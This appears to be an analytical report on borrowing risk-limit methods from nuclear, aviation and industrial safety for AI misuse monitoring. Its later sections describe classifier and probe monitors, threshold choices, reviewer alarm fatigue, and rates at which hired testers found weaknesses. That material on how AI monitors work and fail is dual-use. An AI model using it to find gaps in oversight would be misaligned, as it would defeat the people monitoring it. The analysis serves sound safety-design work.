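No plant runs for 10,000 years, so engineers calculate the frequency of core damage from smaller failures that are common enough to count. They use a *fault tree* to trace a failure back to everything that could cause it, and an *event tree* to follow a mishap forward through the safeguards that could stop it from becoming an accident.

The systems that cool a reactor run mostly on electricity, and plants keep diesel generators in case the main supply fails, as the NRC explains. Suppose a plant has two generators, and each fails to start 2 times in 100. The fault tree for losing both has two branches. They may fail separately, with a probability of 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.0004. Or a single cause, such as contaminated fuel, may disable both, with a probability of, say, 0.001. Either is sufficient, so the analyst adds them to get 0.0014. That figure goes into the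 event tree:

| Event | Probability, given the events above | Frequency per million reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| The plant loses outside power | – | 50,000 |
| Both generators fail | 0.0014 | 70 |
| Nobody restores power in time, and the core is damaged | 0.1 | 7 |
| The containment fails | 0.1 | 0.7 |

This sequence uses up 7 percent of the core damage limit, and the analyst would add the results for every other sequence. An analyst who left out the shared cause would estimate 2 per million instead of 7.

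The FAA's own worked example shows why an acceptable total risk isn't enough. It has seven combinations of failures that would each cause the same catastrophe. Their combined probability is just under one in a billion per flight hour, but three of the seven still break other rules. One of the three includes a hidden fault that arises 4 times in a million hours. Mechanics check for it only every 1,000 hours, so the chance that it is present reaches 0.4 percent. The limit for such faults is 0.1 percent, which makes an aircraft less likely to depend on a backup that failed weeks earlier. To meet that limit, mechanics would have to check every 250 hours.

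### How good were the predictions?

The world's nuclear power plants have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. If all of them had just met the American limit of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, we would expect about two accidents with core damage. There have been three major ones, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. The record is consistent with that rate, since the chance of three or more accidents would be about one in three. It is hard to reconcile with a rate of 1 in 100,000, at which the chance would be about 1 in 900.

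The comparison is crude because it mixes very different designs and leaves out partial meltdowns in some early reactors. It also counts Fukushima as one accident, although three cores melted there. Those meltdowns were not independent, because one tsunami knocked out most of the plant's backup generators. The fault tree above has a branch for this kind of shared cause.

The Space Shuttle is a clearer case of a bad estimate. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of Challenger in 1986. He reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers put the risk of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while NASA's managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA would expect to lose one shuttle in about 300 years of daily launches. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights. The chance of losing at least two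 in that many flights is 39 percent at the engineers' rate and about one in a million at the managers' rate.

The 24 successful flights before Challenger could not have settled the disagreement, because a shuttle with a 1 in 100 risk of failure per flight would complete 24 flights safely 79 percent of the time. But of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed. Feynman thought that a mature design might fail 1 time in 50, and that special care might bring this slightly below 1 in 100. NASA officials set this record aside because those rockets had carried no crew. They also misread a warning from an earlier shuttle flight, when hot gas eroded a rubber seal to a third of the depth at which it would fail. They described this as a safety factor of three, even though the seal was not supposed to erode at all.

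Estimates of the chance that the shuttle's main engines would fail differed even more. NASA's managers put it at 1 in 100,000, engineers at the manufacturer at 1 in 10,000, NASA's own engineers at 1 in 300, and an independent consultant at 1 or 2 in 100. By then, the engines had run for about 250,000 seconds and had about 16 serious failures.

Predictions can also fail because they assume the wrong things about people. Boeing assumed that pilots of the 737 MAX would correct a fault in its flight control software within seconds. Two crews could not, and 346 people died in the crashes of 2018 and 2019. Congress later told the FAA to make manufacturers document pilots' response times more clearly, and the 2024 guidance reflects this.

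### Britain's limits on the risk of death

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, first published its limits in 1988. They originated in the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. The inquiry's chairman, Sir Frank Layfield, wanted the evaluation of risk to be based on public opinion, and according to the HSE, he recommended guidelines on tolerable risk as a basis for public debate. The HSE still uses the framework.

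HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) divides risks into three regions. A risk of death above 1 in 1,000 a year for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, is normally unacceptable whatever the benefits. A risk below 1 in a million a year is broadly acceptable, and the regulator usually requires no further reduction. A risk between these limits can be tolerable, but only if the operator has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable.

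The lowest figure is close to the risk from mains electricity and tiny beside the average person's risk of dying from any cause, which is about 1 in 100 a year when averaged over a lifetime. The upper limits reflect international agreements and the activities that are hardest to control. The HSE admits that these limits "rarely bite". Around 2000, for example, about 1 construction worker in 21,000 died at work each year, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000.

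Most of the pressure on operators therefore comes from the duty to keep reducing the risk. Suppose a safety measure would cut the annual risk to each of a factory's 1,000 neighbours from 5 in 100,000 to 1 in 100,000. Over 25 years it would prevent one death, a benefit the HSE valued at about £1 million in 2001. The owner can't refuse a measure that costs slightly more than that, but could refuse one whose cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, such as £100 million. In practice, inspectors start by expecting owners to follow recognised good practice, whatever the risk estimate.

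Limits on individual risk don't account for how many people die at once. Regulators address this with an *FN curve*, which plots the permitted frequency of accidents that kill N or more people against N. The HSE set one point on the curve by treating an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if its chance is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. It based this limit on the risk from the refineries and chemical stores at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed that risk, and ministers decided that it was just tolerable once the operators had made improvements.

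To extend the curve to larger accidents, someone has to choose its slope. If an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer, one that kills 500 may happen at most once in 50,000 years. A regulator that especially wants to avoid large disasters might require it to be a hundred times rarer, or at most once in 500,000 years. The HSE warns that its criterion may not be suitable even for dam failures.

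### Do the same conditions hold for frontier AI?

The risk limits in aviation, nuclear power and similar industries depend on records of past incidents, components with known failure rates, designs that change slowly, a regulator with power over operators, and a social judgement about how much risk to tolerate. Frontier AI has some incident records but little of the rest.

Incident records for common harms such as fraud exist but are incomplete. Catastrophes have no equivalent of aviation's one severe accident per million flight hours. The NRC's approach doesn't need such a rate to set a limit, because it compares the new risk with familiar ones. Someone still has to estimate the new risk to find out whether a model meets the limit.

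The most serious gap for AI is the lack of known failure rates. The FAA wants manufacturers to use the constant failure rate of a mature component, after early defects have shown up and before the component wears out. An AI company can measure how often a classifier misses known attacks, but that rate will rise as soon as somebody finds a new attack. The nuclear industry never solved this problem either, and the NRC left sabotage out of its safety goals because it had no basis for measuring the risk. Much of the concern about AI is about deliberate misuse, so developers would have to estimate the kind of risk that the NRC excluded.

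Airliners of one type fly for decades, while AI developers replace their models within months. Early failures matter in any new technology. Of the 16 serious failures of the space shuttle's engines, 13 came in the first half of their running time. An AI model replaced so soon may spend most of its life in that early period. Companies keep some safeguards, such as access controls, from one model to the next, and a failure rate for those could stay useful for longer.

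The FAA certifies aircraft designs and the NRC licenses nuclear plants, whereas AI developers have mostly chosen their own risk thresholds. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set thresholds, and warn that thresholds give companies a reason to produce low estimates. The space shuttle shows how inaccurate such estimates can become inside an organisation that wants to launch.

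The social judgement is also missing for AI, but it can be made without better data. The NRC held workshops, asked for public comments and tried out its goals for two years before adopting them. A government could do the same for AI now.

Using the old numbers instead would make the limit for AI depend on arbitrary details such as the unit of measurement. One catastrophe per billion hours is a strict limit for an aircraft, but one per billion conversations would allow a catastrophe every ten days for a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day. The nuclear and industrial limits also differ from each other. The next table applies them to a hypothetical AI disaster that kills a million Americans, out of a population of 340 million.

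| Borrowed rule | Highest tolerable frequency |
|---|---|
| 0.1 percent of each person's risk of accidental death | Once in 6,000 years |
| HSE's limit for 50 deaths, with ten times the deaths ten times rarer | Once in 100 million years |
| HSE's limit for 50 deaths, with ten times the deaths a hundred times rarer | Once in 2 trillion years |

The first rule is so lenient because the NRC wrote it for the few people who live near a power plant. Applied to everyone, it would permit an average of 170 deaths a year. The other two rules depend almost entirely on a slope that was not chosen with a million deaths in mind.

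### Can AI companies borrow the method?

The best argument for borrowing the method is that parts of it work without a base rate. A company could require that no single failure lead to catastrophe, and so refuse to rely on one classifier however well it performs in tests. It could also look for hidden faults, as the FAA requires. If a monitor silently stops working about once a year and staff test it every month, the chance that it is already broken reaches 8 percent just before each test. Daily tests reduce that to 0.3 percent, and the company can run them without knowing how many users are dangerous. Some measures are also cheap enough that the duty to do whatever is reasonably practicable would require them at almost any plausible base rate.

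A tree also shows which guesses matter. In the generator example, halving each generator's own failure rate would cut the risk of losing both by about a fifth, while removing the shared cause would cut it by about 70 percent. A similar calculation could show a company with two classifiers trained on the same data that it should make them more different before making either more accurate. The probabilities would be rough, but even large errors in them might not change the ranking of the safeguards. Koessler and colleagues add that setting a limit in advance makes it harder to decide, after seeing the estimate, that a risk is acceptable.

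Critics can reply that a fault tree contains only the failures that somebody thought of. Engineers have had decades to learn how generators fail, but a new model may fail in ways that no one has seen, and attackers look for whatever the analyst left out. Missing branches make the estimated risk too low, and a precise estimate may persuade managers to stop looking for other failures. The NRC's own advisers acknowledged in 1987 that risk analysis is inevitably incomplete, but they still thought it would help regulators and industry make more balanced decisions.

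The objection applies much more to using the total than to drawing the tree. In 1990 the NRC decided that the uncertainties were still too large to use its numerical goals as licensing standards, even though it had detailed risk assessments of plants built from well-understood parts. AI developers know far less about their systems, so a low calculated probability of catastrophe should not be enough on its own to justify releasing a model. As with precursor analysis, the numbers are more reliable for accidents than for deliberate misuse.

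## What do frequent false alarms do to the people who must answer them?

A fault tree for a monitored chatbot needs a branch for the reviewer who receives a genuine alert and does nothing. The probability on that branch may depend on the alert threshold, because a lower threshold produces more false alarms. *Alarm fatigue* occurs when people who receive many false alarms respond more slowly, more weakly or not at all. Much of the evidence comes from hospitals, where bedside monitors sound whenever a patient's heart rate, breathing or blood oxygen crosses a preset limit.

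### Alarms in intensive care

Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm from 77 intensive care beds at a San Francisco hospital for 31 days (*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, 2014). The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 were audible, which came to 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes at each bed.

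Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 of the alarms for abnormal heart rhythms against other recordings, such as blood pressure, and judged 88.8 percent of them false. This figure applies only to six kinds of rhythm alarm, not to the rest of the 2.5 million alarms. Many of the true alarms were not useful either. Of 168 that correctly reported ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, 93 percent were for episodes too short to need treatment.

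The hospital's choice of thresholds caused some of this. The manufacturer set the alarm for a fast heart rate at 150 beats per minute, and the hospital lowered it to 130. The hospital also added a beep for atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that can last for days, where the manufacturer's default was only a message on the screen. Drew and colleagues list persistent atrial fibrillation among the main causes of excessive alarms.

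They also describe a death reported in newspapers in 2010. A monitor sounded several alarms for a low heart rate before the patient's heart stopped, and nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them.

### Do more alarms make nurses slower?

In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. They counted an alarm as actionable if it led, or should have led, to treatment or a consultation. Only 13 percent of alarms in intensive care and 1 percent on an ordinary ward met this standard. They also timed how long nurses outside a patient's room took to check on the patient after a potentially critical alarm.

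| Nonactionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours | Modelled response time, intensive care | Modelled response time, ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30 to 79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

In the raw data, however, the median response on the ward was slightly faster for the noisiest patients (8.3 minutes) than for the quietest (9.8 minutes). The slow responses were slower for the noisiest patients, with a quarter of their alarms going unanswered for nearly an hour or longer, compared with about 18 minutes or longer for the quietest. The top row for intensive care is based on 70 alarms and the bottom row on only 27. Nurses with noisy patients may also have been busier, and the study was too small to adjust for workload.

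A larger study led by Bonafide did not replicate the effect. The team filmed 551 hours of care by 38 nurses on a medical unit. According to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017), the number of nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours made no difference to response times. Response times did vary with how long the nurse had been on shift, the severity of the patient's condition and the number of patients per nurse. Only 50 of the 11,745 alarms were actionable, and the adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes, according to *Study* in Becker's Hospital Review.

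The failed replication counts against the idea that a burst of false alarms wears a nurse down within hours, but it doesn't show that nurses trust their monitors. Where only one alarm in 235 requires action, a nurse may have learned months ago that most alarms can wait, and a response time of ten minutes suggests this. Comparing two-hour periods would miss such a habit, so a better test would compare whole wards with very different shares of false alarms. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* (2023) states that evidence is lacking on how strongly alarm load is linked to alarm fatigue, and that there is no agreement on how to measure the fatigue.

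### Trusting alarms and trusting silence

Laboratory experiments isolate the effect better, because the experimenter decides how many alarms are false. Bonafide and colleagues cite two from 1995 in which people quickly learned to ignore alarms, or to respond more slowly, when many were false, which is known as the "cry wolf" effect. One of the two papers calls this behaviour *probability matching*, meaning that people respond to roughly the share of alarms they expect to be true. If a quarter of alarms are real and somebody answers a quarter of them without being able to tell which are real, they will miss about three quarters of the real ones.

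Psychologists distinguish *compliance*, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from *reliance*, which is feeling safe when it doesn't. False alarms mainly weaken compliance, while misses weaken reliance. Changing the alert threshold trades one against the other. Suppose the imaginary detector from the discussion of costs is used where the base rate is 1 in 10,000. If it flags 0.1 percent of harmless conversations, about one alert in 23 is real, and one unflagged conversation in 19,000 is harmful. If the threshold is lowered so that it flags 10 percent, only about one alert in 1,000 is real, but only one unflagged conversation in 210,000 is harmful. Reviewers then have less reason to trust an alert, but more reason to assume that an unflagged conversation is harmless.

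Wickens and Dixon pooled the results of 20 studies in 2007 and estimated that people do better without an aid when its reliability is below about 70 percent. Reliability here means the share of all the aid's judgements that are correct, so this threshold is a poor guide when harm is rare. The detector in the first table of this report is 90 percent reliable because it judges 900 of 1,000 conversations correctly, but eleven out of twelve of its alerts are false. A detector that never flagged anything would be 99 percent reliable on the same conversations.

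### Missing what is rarely there

Even a diligent reviewer may overlook harmful conversations because they are so rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) recounts a 2005 study in which Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target. The searchers missed 7 percent of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. Other researchers have since found the same effect with baggage scans, mammograms, skin lesions and driving hazards, so this result has held up much better than the one about nurses.

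Professionals do badly too. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) cites miss rates as high as 30 percent for radiologists and 95 percent for baggage screeners. Rarity doesn't fully explain those figures, since tumours and hidden weapons are hard to see even when they are common.

Researchers disagree about why people miss more targets when targets are rare. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, analyse it as a shift in how much evidence people want before they report a target. If so, the searchers are doing roughly what the cost rule recommends for a low base rate when both errors are equally bad, but a missed weapon is far worse than an unnecessary bag search. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, instead blame lapses of attention,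 based on a study of 60 people who searched for targets that appeared 10 or 50 percent of the time. A company could address the first cause by telling reviewers how bad a miss is, but that would do little for a reviewer whose mind is wandering.

None of these people were reading conversations, which takes longer than glancing at an image and may hold attention better. If something similar happens with text, it affects how a company should test its reviewers. Reviewers who miss 7 percent of the harmful conversations in a test set where half are harmful could still miss 30 percent in their daily work. The company would then set its thresholds as if they missed only 7 percent.

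### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals already use risk thresholds to detect sepsis, a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), each hour's delay in treatment is associated with a 4 percent increase in mortality. A widely used model from Epic, a medical records software company, scores patients for their risk of sepsis and alerts staff when a score exceeds a threshold.

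Wong and colleagues tested the original version on patients at the University of Michigan's hospital and published the results in 2021. The model alerted staff to 18 percent of patients, with a recall of 33 percent and a precision of 12 percent. For every 1,000 patients, it flagged 180, of whom about 22 had sepsis, and missed about 44 others who had it. Staff had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case, and they would have missed two thirds of the cases if they had relied on the alerts alone.

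The model's performance also varied widely between studies. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that the original model scored a randomly chosen sick patient higher than a healthy one 47 to 83 percent of the time, depending on the study. Random guessing would give 50 percent. A hospital that borrowed its threshold from the developer or another hospital could therefore get a very different mix of correct and false alarms.

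In November 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model that learns from each hospital's own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems. The new version ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 82 to 92 percent of the time, a clear improvement. Yet its precision was still low, and staff still received a great many alerts.

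A rough calculation shows why a better model doesn't solve the problem. It assumes that scores for patients with and without sepsis follow bell curves of equal width, that 6.5 percent of patients have sepsis, and that the hospital wants to catch 80 percent of them. About 15 percent of flagged patients would have sepsis at the bottom of the new model's range, and about 31 percent at the top. Even the best of the four hospitals would see more than two false alarms for every real case it caught. Violent planning on a chatbot is likely to be hundreds of times rarer than sepsis in hospital.

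These percentages may also make the model look better than it is, because many studies count each patient once, using the highest score during the stay. A patient who sets off ten false alerts then counts as a single false positive, though a nurse has to deal with all ten.

### How a lower threshold can catch less harm

If reviewers become less accurate as alerts pile up, the number of harmful conversations they stop is

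harmful conversations × detector's recall × reviewers' accuracy.

Lowering the threshold raises recall but reduces accuracy. Imagine a service with a million conversations a day, of which 100 are harmful, and the same imaginary detector as before. Suppose that reviewers recognise nearly every harmful conversation when they have few alerts, and only half when they have 20,000 a day. A simple formula with this property is

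accuracy = 1 / (1 + alerts / 20,000).

| False positive rate | Alerts a day | Harmful conversations flagged | Reviewers' accuracy | Harmful conversations stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 46 | 95% | 44 |
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 66 | 80% | 53 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 75 | 67% | 50 |
| 3% | 30,000 | 87 | 40% | 35 |
| 10% | 100,000 | 96 | 17% | 16 |
| 31% | 310,000 | 99 | 6% | 6 |

The last row uses the threshold that the cost rule gave for this base rate, on the assumption that every flag would lead to the right action. With tired reviewers, the company would stop 6 harmful conversations a day instead of 53 and spend far more on reading. Lowering the threshold helps only if recall rises by a larger percentage than accuracy falls. Between the second and third rows, recall rises by 13 percent and accuracy falls by 17 percent, so the company stops fewer harmful conversations.

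The formula is invented, and the failed replication with nurses is a reason to doubt that accuracy falls so steeply. But the result doesn't depend on fatigue. Suppose reviewers never tire, can read 10,000 conversations a day, and take alerts in random order. With a false positive rate of 1 percent, they read every alert and stop all 75 of the harmful conversations that the detector flags. With a rate of 10 percent, they read only a tenth of the alerts and stop about ten harmful conversations. They could avoid this by reading the highest-scoring alerts first, which would leave the extra alerts unread.

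A low threshold also makes harmful conversations rarer in the queue. The share of alerts that are real falls from 4.4 percent in the first row of the table to 0.1 percent in the fifth. If reviewers of text resemble the people who searched images in the experiments, this rarity alone would make them less accurate, even if the company hired enough reviewers to keep each person's workload constant.

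Hiring more reviewers is still worth the money in this example. Doubling the staff, so that accuracy falls to half at 40,000 alerts instead of 20,000, would raise the maximum number of harmful conversations stopped from 53 to 60 a day, with a false positive rate slightly below 1 percent. At the earlier figure of $10 million per miss, stopping seven more a day would save $70 million daily, enough to cover almost any wage bill.

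### Remedies

Many alarms end by themselves, so one simple way to reduce them is to wait before sounding them. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) examined 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan unit for newborns and found that 87 percent lasted 30 seconds or less. A 30-second delay would have silenced most of them but slowed the response to the rest. A chatbot operator could similarly wait for a few more messages, which may make it obvious that the user is writing a novel. Waiting would suit signs of a developing plan for violence, but it would be a mistake for a request where a single answer could do the damage.

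The obvious way to reduce repeated alerts about the same thing is to group them. Drew and colleagues recommend that monitors signal atrial fibrillation only when it starts and when it ends. The validation of Epic's second model also advises hospitals to silence some alerts. For a chatbot, the equivalent is one alert per user, with all the flagged messages attached. Both recommendations are sensible, but neither study tested them.

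Grading alerts by urgency has a more discouraging record. The monitors in San Francisco used three beeps for a crisis, two for a warning, one for an advisory and a silent message for the rest, and still made a noise 187 times per bed per day. In *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* (2021), 94 percent of blood oxygen alarms were of the less urgent grade, and two thirds of those resolved without anyone silencing them. Grades can't help much if the lower ones interrupt people too. For the nurses whom Bonafide and colleagues filmed in 2015, most alarms sent a text to their phones with a room number and the word "monitor", so they couldn't tell from the text which alarm to answer first. An alert that includes the score and the suspicious passage would at least let a reviewer judge which alert to answer first.

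Training has produced modest gains. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* (2021) reports that after intensive care nurses received a manual, the share of false alarms fell from 79.5 to 48.9 percent, but the share of alarms to which nurses responded effectively rose only from 38.9 to 46.9 percent. Nurses' responses did not quickly recover when there were fewer false alarms, which fits a long-standing habit better than momentary exhaustion. However, a before-and-after comparison can't rule out the effects of other changes on the units.

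The evidence for limiting the number of alerts per person is mostly indirect. In the larger study of nurses, response times depended on how many patients each nurse had, so spreading the same alarms over more staff should help. An alert budget of this kind also requires the operator to decide what happens to the alerts that nobody reads. For example, the chatbot could automatically refuse to continue those conversations.

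Planted test cases have the best experimental support. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce misses of rare targets, including making people slow down and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that worked was inserting bursts of trials with many targets and telling people how they had done, but this also increased false alarms. That searching in pairs failed matters for companies that rely on a second reviewer, who may overlook the same conversations as the first, just as layered classifiers may miss the same cases.

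Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had people search for a letter T among Ls, planted known targets in some of the trials, and gave feedback after each planted target. People then missed fewer of the rare targets. When they searched for both Ts and Os, the benefit was greater for the letter planted more often. People had become better at noticing the features of the planted letter. Eye tracking showed that they did not examine more of each image.

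In the second row of the table, 66 of about 5,000 alerts are real. Adding 500 planted cases would lengthen the queue by only a tenth and raise the share of harmful conversations in it from about 1 percent to 10 percent. But reviewers who practise on requests for bomb recipes may get no better at spotting a stalker. The company would need to keep varying the cases, and it still couldn't plant a kind of harm that nobody had thought of. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023) found that paying people for finding rare targets also reduces their tendency to miss them, but a bonus for each confirmed harm would tempt reviewers to confirm too many.

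### OpenAI's reviewers

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes the staff who review users' plans to harm others as "a small team". The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that a tiny group has to search through millions of ChatGPT messages and can't keep up with the disturbing ones. One of the workers, Sarah, felt like she was reading people's diaries for a living.

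If that is right, OpenAI is in the lower half of the table, where a lower alert threshold would make things worse unless the company also hired more reviewers or sorted the queue better. But "tiny" and "small" are too vague to place the company on the table. Outsiders would need to know how many alerts each reviewer handles in a shift, how long a serious alert waits, and what share of planted cases the team catches. OpenAI could publish all three without revealing anything about its users or helping anyone evade detection.

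Overload also can't explain every failure. Reviewers saw the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account and decided against calling the police. In other cases no alert existed, so more reviewers would not have helped. When some users were losing touch with reality in long conversations with ChatGPT, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that the company was not yet searching for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

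## How are alert thresholds set for live AI conversations?

The detectors at a large chatbot company flag more conversations than staff can read, so software makes most of the decisions. It may refuse to answer or pass the conversation to a slower, more accurate detector, and each of these steps needs its own threshold. The AI developers Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI have published how they chose their thresholds, and they used quite different rules.

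### From a score to a decision

The most direct kind of monitor is a *text classifier*, a separate language model that reads the conversation and scores how likely it is to be harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the ones Anthropic built for its Claude models. One classifier checks what the user writes. Another rescores the answer after every token (a word or piece of a word), and the system stops the answer when the score passes the threshold.

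Running a second language model on every conversation takes a lot of computation. An *activation probe* takes much less because it reuses activations, the numbers that the chatbot's own model computes while processing the text. A probe can be as simple as a weighted sum of these numbers. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues) reports that such probes perform about as well as a separate classifier 2 percent of the size of the chatbot's model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on a medium-sized open model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small text classifier needs 8 billion.

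A company that scores every token has to choose how to turn thousands of scores into one decision. A single odd word can score high by accident, so Cunningham and colleagues average the scores of neighbouring tokens and flag the conversation when the running average passes the threshold. Longer conversations still produce more false alarms.

A *second-stage model* examines only what the first stage flags. A first-stage false alarm then uses some computing time instead of causing a refusal, so the company can set the first-stage threshold much lower. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tests a version with two thresholds on one probe score. The system lets through everything below the lower threshold, flags everything above the upper one, and sends the cases in between to a language model. Human reviewers come last, and a company can leave them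 out when the action is as mild as refusing to answer.

### A day's alerts

Suppose a chatbot holds 100 million conversations a day, and 1 in 100,000 of them, or 1,000 a day, is harmful. A detector with 90 percent recall catches 900 of these. If its false positive rate is 0.1 percent, it also flags about 100,000 harmless conversations, so only 0.9 percent of the conversations it flags are harmful. If each reviewer can read 50,000 conversations a year, the company would need about 740 reviewers to read the alerts. Reviewers who see so few real cases also tend to overlook them.

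A second stage with 90 percent recall and a 1 percent false positive rate would keep 810 of the 900 harmful conversations caught by the first, and 1,000 of the 100,000 false alarms. Precision would rise to 45 percent, and 13 reviewers could read all the remaining alerts, but the company would miss another 90 harmful conversations.

| | Harmful conversations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Precision |
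|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 900 | 100,000 | 0.9% |
| Both stages, independent errors | 810 | 1,000 | 45% |
| Both stages, if the second repeats 20% of the first's false alarms | 810 | 20,000 | 3.9% |

The middle row is correct only if a harmless conversation flagged by the first stage is no more likely than other harmless conversations to be flagged by the second. This is rarely plausible, because the first stage's false alarms include thrillers about poisonings and questions from chemistry students, which almost any detector is likely to flag.

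If the company measured the 1 percent false positive rate on ordinary traffic, it can't rule out the worst case, in which the second stage flags every one of the first stage's false alarms again. Running the second stage on all traffic would flag about a million harmless conversations a day, and these could include all 100,000 of the first stage's false alarms. The relationship between the two stages' errors has much less effect on how many harmful conversations they catch. With 90 percent recall at each stage, the two together must catch between 800 and 900. The company should therefore measure the second stage's false positive rate on harmless conversations that the first stage has already flagged.

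Two different kinds of detector should make less similar errors. Cunningham and colleagues compared scores on about 7,000 attempts to obtain dangerous information. A probe agreed less with a text classifier than two text classifiers agreed with each other, and combining the probe with a text classifier stopped more attempts than combining two text classifiers. But these were all attempts at misuse, so the comparison doesn't show how often a probe and a text classifier raise the same false alarm.

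### Anthropic's caps on false positives

Anthropic put catching misuse ahead of everything else in its first prototype, which refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chatbot site.

For an improved version, Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most attempted misuse within three limits on false positives. This is the Neyman-Pearson rule with three limits instead of one. On WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, the classifiers could raise the refusal rate by at most 0.5 percentage points in longer conversations and flag at most 5 percent of single questions. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that models tend to refuse, they could raise the refusal rate by at most 5 percentage points.

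The new classifiers, which covered only chemical weapons, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points (about 19 conversations) on 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations and added 23.7 percent to computing costs. With a different set of rules that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the same method had a false positive rate of about 1.74 percent. A company that adds topics to a monitor can expect more false alarms, even if it strictly caps the false alarm rate for each topic.

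Cunningham and colleagues then rebuilt this older design and compared it with three newer ones. The last column gives the number of serious weaknesses that hired testers found.

| Design | Computing cost relative to the older design | Refusals on live traffic | Serious weaknesses per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, rebuilt | 100% | 0.073% | 19 |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 150% | 0.038% | 9 |
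| Small text classifier, then a larger one | 28% | 0.036% | 9 |
| Probe, then a text classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 5 |

In the last design, the probe passes about 5.5 percent of traffic to the text classifier. The system refuses when a weighted sum of the two scores is too high, which happens in about 1 in 110 of the cases sent to the classifier.

Most of the drop in refusals from 0.38 to 0.05 percent did not come from the newest design. The rebuilt older design refused only 0.073 percent of live traffic when Cunningham and colleagues set it to refuse 0.1 percent of WildChat. The newest design's larger gain is that it needs less computing power. Its gain in protection is uncertain, because testers found 13 serious weaknesses in the older design and one in the newest but made fewer attempts on the newest. If the newest design were no stronger than the older one, they would have had about a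 12 percent chance of finding one or none.

Neither Anthropic paper gives precision on live traffic. If 1 query in 100,000 were harmful and the newest system refused every harmful one, 98 percent of its refusals would be of harmless queries. That error rate may be tolerable for refusing a query, but not for banning a user.

### Google's weights

Google DeepMind's probes are designed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates, without capping false positives or misses. The false positive rate on ordinary prompts had a weight of 50, and the miss rate had a weight of 5. The false positive rate on harmless security questions had a weight of 2, but the data they used to set the threshold contained no such questions, so this weight affected only the final test scores.

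Google's weights count the false alarm rate ten times as heavily as the miss rate. Because harmless prompts vastly outnumber harmful ones, a single miss still counts far more than a single false alarm. If 1 prompt in 100,000 is harmful, one miss counts as much as 10,000 false alarms. If 1 in a million is harmful, it counts as much as 100,000. The weights therefore combine the base rate with a judgment about how bad each error is, and anyone who wants to dispute that judgment must first guess the base rate.

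Kramár and colleagues first gave misses a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 because the probes missed so many attacks. For the probe they selected, the change cut misses on short attacks from 17 to 9 percent and raised false alarms on ordinary coding prompts from 0.2 to 0.7 percent. On the illustrative day, that would mean roughly 6,000 extra false alarms for each extra attack caught. Sending about 8 percent of prompts to a language model for a second check produced a lower overall error than using the probe or the language model alone, although the margins of error were wide.

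### Reflection AI's cap on whole sessions

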